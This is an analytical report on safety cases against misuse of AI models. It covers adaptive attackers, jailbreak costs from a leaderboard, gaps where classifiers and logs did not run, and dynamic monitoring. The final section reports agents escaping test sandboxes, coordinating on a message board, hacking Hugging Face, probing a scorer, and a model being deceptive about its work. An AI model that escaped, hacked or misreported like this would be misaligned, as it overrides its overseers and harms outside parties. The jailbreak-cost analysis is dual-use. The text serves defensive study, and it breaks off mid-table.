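Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three numbers and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. He also thought analysts should model how an intelligent opponent pursues its goals, given what it knows, rather than directly assign a probability to what it will do.

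Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use small invented examples to show how badly the probabilities analysts assign to attacks can fail. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and picks the middle one. The two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might copy whichever attack the analysts thought most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have been just as accurate. A developer that publishes its safety case should expect both kinds of attacker to read it.

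Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between two plans, each aimed at a different port. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so under a conventional analysis the defender should expect plan B and spend everything on protecting the port it targets.

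The figures in the example give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Protect port B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional recommendation is right in the top row. In the middle row, 40% of the time the attacker discovers that B won't work and switches to A at the unprotected port. In the bottom row, the attacker uses A whenever it will work. When a defender can't tell which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which here means protecting both ports. This leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if attackers can learn nothing, and 198,000 fewer if they can research both plans.

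People attacking an AI assistant are usually closer to the bottom of this table than terrorists are. Anyone with a free account can send a request and see at once whether the assistant answers it, whereas a terrorist can't easily rehearse an attack on a port. A developer takes a risk if it puts nearly all its effort into defending against the method it expects next, because attackers can test several methods in an afternoon.

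### When past attacks mislead

Records of past misuse may not spare a developer from guesswork. Brown and Cox give an example in which the defender has records of more than 2,000 attacks but doesn't know that some attackers were much better trained than others.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
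| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for either group, but the defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that A is the bigger weakness. B looks harmless there because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts to use it. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and attackers turn to B, their success rate will roughly double instead of falling by three quarters as the bottom row suggests.

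An AI developer's logs could mislead in the same way. If skilled attackers mostly used the public interface while amateurs tried stolen enterprise logins, enterprise accounts would look safe until the skilled attackers started using them.

Ezell defended the formula by arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples prove little about real terrorism. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but it doesn't establish how often the formula misleads in practice. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. If this carries over to misuse, it is a problem for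 the uplift model, which takes the number of attempts and the attackers' patience from a survey of experts.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences "a philosophically suitable framework". This can be reconciled with Cox's criticism, because "a function of" allows each quantity to depend on the others. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) had already proposed a way to estimate threat that accounts for attackers changing targets in response to security spending. The three quantities are therefore good headings for a safety case, as long as its author doesn't estimate each one separately and assume it will stay fixed.

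### Four ways to adapt

Attackers of an AI assistant can adapt in at least four ways, which cause trouble for different claims.

| Adaptation | Claim at risk in a threat-organised case | Claim at risk in a weakness-organised case |
|---|---|---|
| A new method on the same access path | The red team's results don't overstate how long evasion takes | Safeguards on that path catch the stated share of misuse |
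| A move to another access path | The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones attackers face | The inventory includes every path, and misuse follows the assumed pattern across them |
| Skill borrowed from a published jailbreak | Red-teamers are more capable than the attackers in this branch | The stated detection rate holds on every path where the jailbreak works |
| A move to another developer's model | An attacker who gives up on this assistant does no more harm than one with no AI | None, because the case covers only the developer's own systems |

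A new attack method is hard to notice because successful evasion triggers no alert, so the developer's dashboard may look the same as before. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a rule against tuning the safeguards to the red team's test. This helps a little, because tuned safeguards might stop the red team but miss attackers who use other methods.

Borrowed skill is a particular problem for a safety case whose branches follow attackers' abilities. The branch about novices assumes they are bad at evading safeguards, but a novice can use a downloaded universal jailbreak without its inventor's talent. That assumption can then fail even if the novice's budget and knowledge of biology are unchanged. Clymer and colleagues expect many more people to search for jailbreaks after release than before it. Many of them will have no harmful plans but may still share what they find.

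Clymer and colleagues simulate the effect of a sudden universal jailbreak. They assume that its release doesn't change how often attempts occur or how they are spaced. That assumption is weakest in this situation, because people who had dismissed the idea of an attempt might make one once they heard that it was easy.

The last adaptation is to switch to a competitor's assistant, which can leave every claim about the first developer's safeguards true. The attacker may get what they want there, so attackers can succeed even if each developer's safety case is sound. Attackers who switch also add to the number of attempts in the uplift calculation of a developer with weaker safeguards, so its safety case can fail because a competitor's safeguards improved. In the invented uplift example, two extra attackers a year were enough to exceed the threshold.

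### What an attacker with a choice of paths faces

In the access-path table, the average detection rate across the public interface, enterprise accounts and the internal tool, weighted by traffic, is:

0.90 × 95% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 20% = 93.8%

An attacker who uses the internal tool goes unnoticed in 80% of sessions, about 13 times as often as the average detection rate suggests. If the developer improved detection on the public interface to 99%, the average would rise to 97.4%, but this attacker would still be detected in only 20% of sessions.

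Few attackers can get a staff login, and the rest still face a detection rate of at least 90%. The useful number for any attacker is the lowest detection rate among the paths they can reach, adjusted for how hard those paths are to reach.

Attackers' ability to choose between routes also makes it harder to decide what to repair. Improving the internal tool was the better repair if more than about 3% of misuse came through it, but that percentage depends partly on what the developer does. Once detection on the internal tool passes 90%, enterprise accounts become the easier option for anyone who can use both, and further work on the internal tool won't stop them.

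Cox suggests handling this with what he calls a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response is least attractive to the attacker. With only three paths, a developer could do this in a spreadsheet. Finding out what attackers know is harder. An outsider, for example, may not know that the internal tool has lighter filtering.

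### How one missing path can change the result

The uplift example has ten attempts a year and a threshold of 0.30. Risk is 0.09 with no AI, 0.80 with an unguarded assistant and 0.345 with a guarded one, so the guarded assistant passes with an uplift of 0.255. Now suppose that a share *f* of the attackers finds a path with no safeguards, such as a customer's trial service that nobody shut down. Then:

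Risk = (1 − f) × 0.345 + f × 0.80 = 0.345 + 0.455f

Uplift = 0.345 + 0.455f − 0.09 = 0.255 + 0.455f

The uplift passes 0.30 when *f* is about 10%, which is one person if there are ten attempts a year. The case then fails because it omits one path, even if the developer chose the right attacker and estimated their skill, budget and patience perfectly, and the red team tested the public interface well.

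This calculation assumes that the attackers who find the path are as patient, on average, as the rest. But someone willing to spend six months on an attempt seems more likely to find it than someone who gives up after a month. For the 180-day attackers, removing the safeguards raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20. If they were the only ones to find the path, the added risk would be 10 × *f* × 0.10 = *f*, and the case would fail once *f* reached 4.5%. For the 30-day attackers, the chance rises only from 0.005 to 0.02, so if they were the only ones to find it, the case would not fail until *f* reached 30%. The correlations that Cox complained about can therefore change the share of attackers who must find the path for the case to fail from 30% to 4.5%, even if the safeguards stay the same.

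### Testing with fixed attacks

A fixed test runs the same prepared attacks against every model. An adaptive test lets the attacker see the result of an attack and try a different one, as Clymer and colleagues' red team can. Fixed tests are cheaper, and they allow a fair comparison between developers.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a large fixed test that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran on flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. The researchers started with 67 known techniques, most of them from research papers, public code and online communities, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

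The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable help with at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on a few requests and stopped testing it in any domain where it worked on fewer than half of them.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one:

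| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

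The estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and tries the attacks in random order. The attacker tests each attack on eight requests and runs about a hundred more trials only if it works on at least half of them. The cost is roughly the price per query, times the number of queries spent on each attack, times the number of attacks the attacker has to try. Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten different weaknesses make a model easier to break than ten versions of the same one. The eight-request test alone cuts the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

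"Over $14,200" means the testers found no universal jailbreak in that domain. The figure is a statistical lower bound, and it would have been higher if they had tried more attacks. If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in that pool would work. The bound doesn't cover attacks from outside the pool, and the identical entries for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that the two are equally secure.

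The uneven results for Grok 4.5 suggest that attackers could also adapt by switching domains. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5, but results in the other four domains were the same or worse. A safety case about biological weapons might have recorded the improvement in biology as a success. But someone who mainly wanted to kill a lot of people could move to chemistry, and the claim that harm is possible only through one pathway would be false.

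### What skill adds, and what the test leaves out

Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer didn't tailor the attacks to either model, and Timm and colleagues expect that tailoring them would have produced more jailbreaks.

In this test, it would be fair to say either that Grok 4.5's safeguards stop 94% of attacks or that they stop 23%, if stopping an attack means preventing it from becoming a universal jailbreak. A detection rate in a weakness-organised case's access-path table therefore needs a note about whose attacks the developer used to measure it.

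The ranking of weak points changed much less than the success rates did. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the red-teamer mostly did better where the random test also did better. A low-effort random test may therefore be a good way to find out which safeguards to repair first, even though it greatly understates what a skilled person could do.

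Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and change in response to its answers, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can work particularly well against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence of better safeguards, since the same attacks broke two other models hundreds of times. But people who want to misuse those two assistants have the most reason to use adaptive attacks, and the test didn't measure how long they would need to succeed.

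The test's jailbreak counts are probably too low. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. The test also didn't assess whether the models' dangerous answers were correct or how much they would help someone cause harm. It supports claims about how easily people can get past safeguards on one access path, the developer's programming interface, but a safety case needs other evidence about uplift.

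### A minimum for every developer

Timm and colleagues use their test to define the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these types reliably yields usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. Several developers already meet the standard with defences they have described publicly. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

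They state that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, and that a full safety case would need much more. Failing the standard is therefore a serious defeater in a safety case, while passing it removes one reason for doubt.

A shared minimum may be more valuable against attackers who move between developers, because it directs effort to the weakest model, which no developer's own safety case does. An attacker who can use any of the four models will choose the cheapest to jailbreak. That was Grok 4.5, for which a universal jailbreak in at least one domain cost about $58. If SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, fixed its model, the lowest cost would rise to $278, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Further improvements to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't change the lowest cost.

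The comparison covers only models that developers run on their own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can tamper with it directly and avoid any outside filters. The testers themselves used open-weight models to rate the harmful requests for the test set, because proprietary models often refused.

### Deterrence without perfect security

Safeguards can be worth having even if a determined person could get past them. In the uplift example, every attacker who keeps going eventually gets answers, but the safeguards still remove 64% of the uplift because many people give up first. Clymer and colleagues call the time attackers are prepared to spend their "willingness to pay". They suggest that experts might not need the equations in a clear-cut case, where getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant's answers would save and the attacker is better off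 without the assistant.

Brown and Cox also value deterrence, and suggest that a defender could put attackers off by revealing credible information about its countermeasures. In their two-port example, an attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time, whereas one who can research neither always attacks. They describe the first case as the lowest risk to the defender. By their own figures, though, the informed attacker succeeds 72% of the time and the uninformed one 60%, because the informed attacker calls off only attacks that would have failed. To reduce harm, a safeguard has to discourage people who would otherwise have succeeded, which it can do by making success require more resources than they are willing to commit.

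Whether a cost is high enough depends on the attacker's budget. A novice with the full $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow could pay any of the figures below the bound in FAR.AI's table. Clymer and colleagues count anyone with less than $30,000 as a novice, so some of their novices could afford even a proven cost of $14,200. But FAR.AI's figures include only the price of queries. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would also spend time building them and might have to replace banned accounts. Identity checks and bans help by making each experiment more expensive, which slows the attacker's learning as well as the misuse itself.

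Deterrence is less effective against patient attackers. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits to act until the chance of success is high enough. An average over the year is a poor guide to this attacker's chances, for the same reason that an average over access paths is. If an assistant's safeguards failed completely on 5% of days, someone who needed a single answer would usually be refused on a randomly chosen day, but would probably get it within a few weeks by trying every day.

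Sharing jailbreaks is a bigger problem for any argument based on cost. One person might spend $14,200 finding a universal jailbreak and post it online, and if a hundred others used it, the cost would come to $142 each. The finder might be a hobbyist with no interest in weapons, so how much dangerous people would pay would matter little. A developer that relies on cost therefore also has to show that a published jailbreak will stop working before many people can use it.

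## Keeping the case valid after release

Whether a published jailbreak stops working in time depends on how quickly the developer responds, and no test before release can establish that. A safety case meant to last for months therefore needs both an assessment at launch and a claim that the developer will notice and correct any problem before the risk crosses the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues base this claim on three policies:

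1. **Test before release.** The developer doesn't deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold.
2. **Keep testing.** The red team goes on looking for holes for as long as the assistant is in use, and picks up jailbreaks that other people have found.
3. **Correct within a month.** If the tests predict that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

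Testing after release helps only if someone acts on the results, so the case depends on the company's staff as well as its classifiers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release to check whether they can respond in the time they have allowed.

### A simulated failure of the safeguards

To see whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. They run the simulation many times and record how often attempts succeed before and after that day.

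Risk climbs after the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off at a higher value. With the example's settings, it takes three months to cross the threshold. The rise is gradual because a novice still has months of work to do, even with an assistant that answers everything. A developer that can respond within a month therefore has time to repair the safeguards or, if it can't, to restrict access.

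One of the simulation's three assumptions is that the assistant behaves like the unguarded version once the safeguards fail, which is suitably pessimistic. Another is that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts or bunch them together, which is optimistic.

The remaining assumption is that how fast an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance and on which assistant is available. In the simulation, two novices who each have a 2% chance of success are therefore interchangeable, even if one has a laboratory and all the materials and is stuck on a single question that the assistant keeps refusing. A jailbreak would raise that person's chance of success within a day, and the simulation would not capture the increase.

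The simulation's pseudo-code also seems to count an attacker's progress before the jailbreak twice. If the program that produced the three-month figure has the same error, it overstates how fast risk rises, and correcting it would give the developer more time.

A footnote describes the month as the time the developer needs to notice and reduce the risk, but in the tree of claims the month starts only when the developer has identified the problem. If it starts then, a developer that takes the full month has at most two months to notice the failure before risk crosses the threshold.

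A limit on each failure also doesn't restrict the number of failures. In the invented uplift example, the guarded assistant has an uplift of 0.255, the unguarded one 0.71, and the threshold is 0.30. If risk jumped to the unguarded level whenever the safeguards failed, the developer could stay within the threshold with about 36 days of failure a year (0.045 ÷ 0.455 is about 10%). Two month-long failures would exceed that. This allowance is too strict for a slow harm, since risk takes time to build up, but about right for a fast one.

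### How fast is fast enough

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, use a 2014 hijacking to show that quick detection is worth little when nobody is ready to respond. On 17 February, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked it and was heading for Geneva. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed at 6:02.

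They build on an idea from the security writer Schwartau, who compares three lengths of time:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the attacker needs to succeed. For an AI assistant, it starts when the safeguards fail. D is how long the defender, here the developer, takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the developer takes to react by repairing the safeguards or closing the attacker's path.

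Suppose the developer takes 10 days to notice a jailbreak and another 20 to repair it. If a harm needs 90 days of laboratory work with the assistant's help, the repair comes with 60 days to spare. For a fast harm of the kind Clymer and colleagues leave open, such as a network attack that needs a few answers and three days of work, the repair comes 27 days too late.

Even in the slow case, the developer may have less time to respond than it seems. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which designs physical protection for nuclear sites, measures time from detection and compares the guards' travel time with the delay the intruder still faces. An attacker who had finished 70 of the 90 days' work when the safeguards failed would need only 20 more, so a 30-day response would come too late. The developer should compare its response time with the time still needed by the attackers who are furthest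 along, or show that few enough attackers are that close to finishing.

Sandia's slides also state that an alarm doesn't count as detection until an operator has assessed it. By that standard, if someone reads a log only once a week, detection can take a week, even if the classifier flagged the session immediately.

For the fast harm, the developer would have to bring D + R below three days. It probably couldn't retrain and test a classifier in that time, but it might notice the problem within hours and close the affected path if someone with the authority to do so was on duty at night and at weekends. If the harm takes only an hour, no response will be quick enough, so the developer has to stop the first answer from getting out or keep the capability out of the model.

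Records of ordinary computer crime suggest that detection is often the longest part. Farhang and Grossklags found exact discovery times for 150 malware and hacking incidents in a public database that runs to 2016. Victims took an average of 198 days to discover an incident, and they discovered only about a third within 60 days. In the four incidents with exact times for both theft and discovery, the thieves had the data before anyone noticed, so even an instant repair after discovery would have come too late. In one of these, in July 2013, the thieves took two days to steal the data and the victim took 15 to find out.

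These figures are old and cover only incidents that organisations disclosed and chose to date. A developer should also notice misuse sooner than a company notices a hidden intruder, because every request passes through the developer's servers, but only if it keeps logs.

### What makes the developer reopen the case

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, list changes that can invalidate a safety case in industries such as rail and nuclear power. Regulators may add a requirement, engineers may change the design, or the owner may want to run a plant for longer than planned. Failures may be more common than predicted, and operators may begin to use the system differently. Kelly and McDermid think revision is almost inevitable even if nothing changes, because the first version relies on predictions that will be corrected with experience.

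Which of these changes gets noticed depends on how the author divided the case.

| Event | Threat-organised case | Weakness-organised case | Where the news comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of attacker shows interest | Add or revise a branch | Revise only claims that assumed less skill | Police, intelligence services, account investigations |
| Users find a way to make the model more capable | Revise the uplift estimates | No obvious trigger, though each missed session may now do more harm | Capability tests, outside researchers |
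| A commercial service makes a hard step in the route easier | Revise the route | No obvious trigger | Specialists in the field |
| A partner gets a new way to reach the model | No obvious trigger unless someone asks who could use it | Add a row to the inventory | The developer's change records |
| Engineers replace a classifier | Repeat the red-team test | Repeat the tests on each path that uses it | The developer's change records |
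| Someone reports a jailbreak | Revise branches whose attackers could use it | Revise paths where it works | Bug bounties, social media |
| Misuse occurs on a path without logs | No trigger | No trigger | Nobody |

Most events that affect a weakness-organised case happen inside the company, so a program could open a review whenever someone adds a login route or changes a filter. News that affects a threat-organised case comes largely from outside, so somebody has to look for it. Either kind of case can also use the other's review triggers. For example, a team with a threat-organised case could ask who might use each new partner connection before it opens.

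### Activity that no monitor sees

The last row of the table describes something close to what happened at Anthropic. The company uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic said in its report on the episode that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

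A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Nobody received an alert that would have prompted a review of either kind of case. A case organised by weaknesses might still have listed the platforms correctly, with "classifiers" beside them.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The result is fairly reassuring about what people asked for, although a model reading transcripts could miss a project that someone had split into innocent-looking questions. It is only weak evidence for the safeguards, because a review after the fact can't stop anyone. Eleven months is also longer than the most patient attacker in the invented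 uplift example spends on an attempt.

Two easy checks could expose a gap like this, but only on paths in the developer's inventory. Staff can send harmless test requests that the classifiers ought to block, and confirm that each one is blocked and logged. They can also watch for an absence of flags. If a classifier wrongly flags even one innocent exchange in 100,000, then 133 million exchanges should produce about 1,330 flags, and a total of zero means something is broken.

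### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case builds in checks of this kind by tying claims to measurements from the running system, so that a bad reading automatically casts doubt on the claim. Cârlan and colleagues proposed the approach for frontier AI in 2024. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) had described it for aviation in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes the aim as checking, while the system runs, whether the assumptions made during design still hold.

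*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk on aircraft that steer themselves along a runway using a camera and a neural network, gives the clearest account of the mechanics. Engineers calculate metrics from measures, which are quantities they can observe directly. An indicator is a target value for a metric over a stated period, and it belongs to a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence in the case. The safety case's author can also attach a condition to evidence, such as that a monitor has sent a signal in each of the last three time steps. A condition like that could have revealed the missing logs at Anthropic.

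The software colours each claim green, orange or red according to the confidence it deserves, and passes the colours up the tree. Under the strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red. Under a more permissive rule, the claim above doesn't turn red if any of the claims beside the red one is green. The strict rule is better for a case divided by access path, because attackers will use the red path even if the others are green.

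Denney and colleagues also have a rule for revising probabilities. If an event occurred *m* times in *N* trials, its probability is *p* = *m*/*N*, and the case allows for *k* × *p* occurrences in the next *k* trials. Suppose the red team beat the safeguards on enterprise accounts in 20 of 1,000 attempts, or 2%. The next 500 attempts should include about 10 successes. If there are 25, the revised probability is 45/1,500, or 3%. (The slides put the expected number into this last formula where the observed one belongs, which would leave the probability at 2% whatever happened.)

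The developer could then improve the safeguard or accept the extra risk, as long as total risk stayed below its target. If it exceeded the target, Denney and colleagues would call for stopping operations and redesigning the system.

This rule works better for aircraft on a runway than for jailbreaks. The red team succeeded in 5% of its latest 500 attempts, and the 3% figure is lower only because it includes 1,000 older attempts by people who didn't yet know the new method. When attackers are learning, the developer should give recent results more weight or restart the count. The developer also has no measurement equivalent to the aircraft's distance from the centreline, because people who successfully misuse the assistant try to avoid detection.

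Practical applications of the method remain scarce even outside AI, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which concerns robots that work alongside people.

### What developers do after release

Developers have implemented parts of this without building a full dynamic case. Bug bounties come closest to the continued red-teaming that Clymer and colleagues want. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as complete in October, after Anthropic compared the method with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

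An automated system can search all year, which should shorten the time to notice a new jailbreak. But Anthropic judged its own success, and two methods that find similar numbers of jailbreaks might miss the same ones. A bounty on a classifier also doesn't reveal where the classifier isn't running. Anthropic already had a bounty programme in February, when the filters on its feedback platforms were still off.

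Companies also publish what they learn about attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several accounts for using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to the Turkish news report *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* (TRT Haber). Announcements like this are useful for a threat-organised case, which otherwise has to rely on experts' guesses about how many people try to misuse a model. They cover only the people a developer caught, so the number of blocked accounts is at best a minimum.

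Periodic risk reports bring the evidence together. Anthropic promises regular reports, plus a comparison with the previous report whenever it releases a new model or within 30 days of realising that an internal model needs such a comparison. The blogger thezvi objects that three to six months is a long interval when new models appear every two months. If reports are six months apart, a change just after one report could come nearly six months before the next, about twice as long as risk took to cross the threshold in the simulation.

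Regular reports at least make a company revisit its earlier conclusions. One of the numbered claims in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so the company has to defend a completeness claim in public. In the same edition, it raised its risk rating for harm from misaligned models from very low to low. But the February rating came about nine months into the classifier gap, and the filters stayed off for about two more months.

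Outside reviewers may notice problems that a company's own staff have stopped seeing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give six employees of METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, access similar to its own risk team's. METR will publish an analysis, from which Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of confidential information. The access excludes users' data, so METR can ask whether every path has working logs but presumably can't search conversations for misuse itself.

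### Whether revising the case slows repairs

An engineer who has just found a jailbreak may see a safety case as an obstacle. Each daily patch in the Clymer case changes the design, and having to revise the case before each patch would slow repairs. For the three-day attack, one day of paperwork would use a third of the time available.

A hurried repair to a safety case can break another part of it. Kelly and McDermid divide a revision into a damage phase, in which engineers trace which claims a change affects, and a recovery phase, in which they restore the argument. The phases can repeat several times, because a repair to one part may damage another.

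Suppose reviewers can handle 250 flagged sessions a day and usually receive 200. To stop a new jailbreak, an engineer makes the classifier stricter, and flags double to 400 a day. The jailbreak no longer works, but the backlog grows by 150 sessions a day. After a week it reaches 1,050, more than four days' work, so the claim that reviewers act on suspicious enterprise sessions within one day is no longer true. Kelly and McDermid describe a similar problem on British trains, where a driver who hears a warning buzzer too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. An engineer who could see which claims depended on the reviewers would have reason to add staff or adjust the filter before the backlog built up.

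Most repairs can be both quick and careful. Denney and colleagues separate updates during a mission from updates between missions, and a developer could do something similar. Daily patches could go out after a fixed set of automatic tests, within limits the safety case already allows. Larger changes would wait until someone had traced their effects. In an emergency, the engineer on duty would close the path first and revise the case the next day.

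The revision is still worth doing once the emergency is over. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) count corporate memory among the benefits of writing a security case. Without a record, an engineer who reopens the path six months later may not know why a colleague closed it.

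## Safety cases when the adversary is the model itself

Most attackers in the earlier examples were people. But in 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of the closed environments where it trained and tested them, although nobody had told them to. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. A safety case for training a model, or for using it inside the company, therefore has to treat the model as a possible adversary.

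### How an agent differs from a human attacker

An agent's aims are hard to state because nobody chose them directly. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. If cheating earns a high score, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Such an agent might attack a company only because the attack helps with a task.

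The model's skill also grows from one version to the next, so showing that the last version couldn't escape is weak evidence that the new one can't. A new version can also be less trustworthy. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done.

Developers also run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and 1,200 copies search independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the copies can't communicate, only one or two are likely to get out. If one can post its method where the others will see it, all 1,200 might follow. (Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the chance of a first success may be lower than 70%, but copies that share partial results could push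 it back up.)

Deterrence is less useful here. In the uplift model, safeguards work because people give up, but OpenAI had trained one of the models in the July incident to be highly persistent. But the developer has more control over an agent than over a stranger with a free account. It can read much of the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), rerun the agent thousands of times, change its training tasks or switch it off.

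### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The agents ran in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with no direct internet access, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet.

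Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents tried to learn something useful to the others by running experiments that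 could have ruined their own chances.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. By then the agents could already produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Both teams of investigators had the agents' written reasoning and still described the motive differently, so a safety case author who has to specify an agent's aims before it acts will probably get them wrong.

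### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

OpenAI's technical report contains enough dates to compare what the agents did with how the company responded.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | A team noticed some of the access, and activity on a message board, at around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
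| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package service, having taken administrator control of it in late June | Responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they had found |
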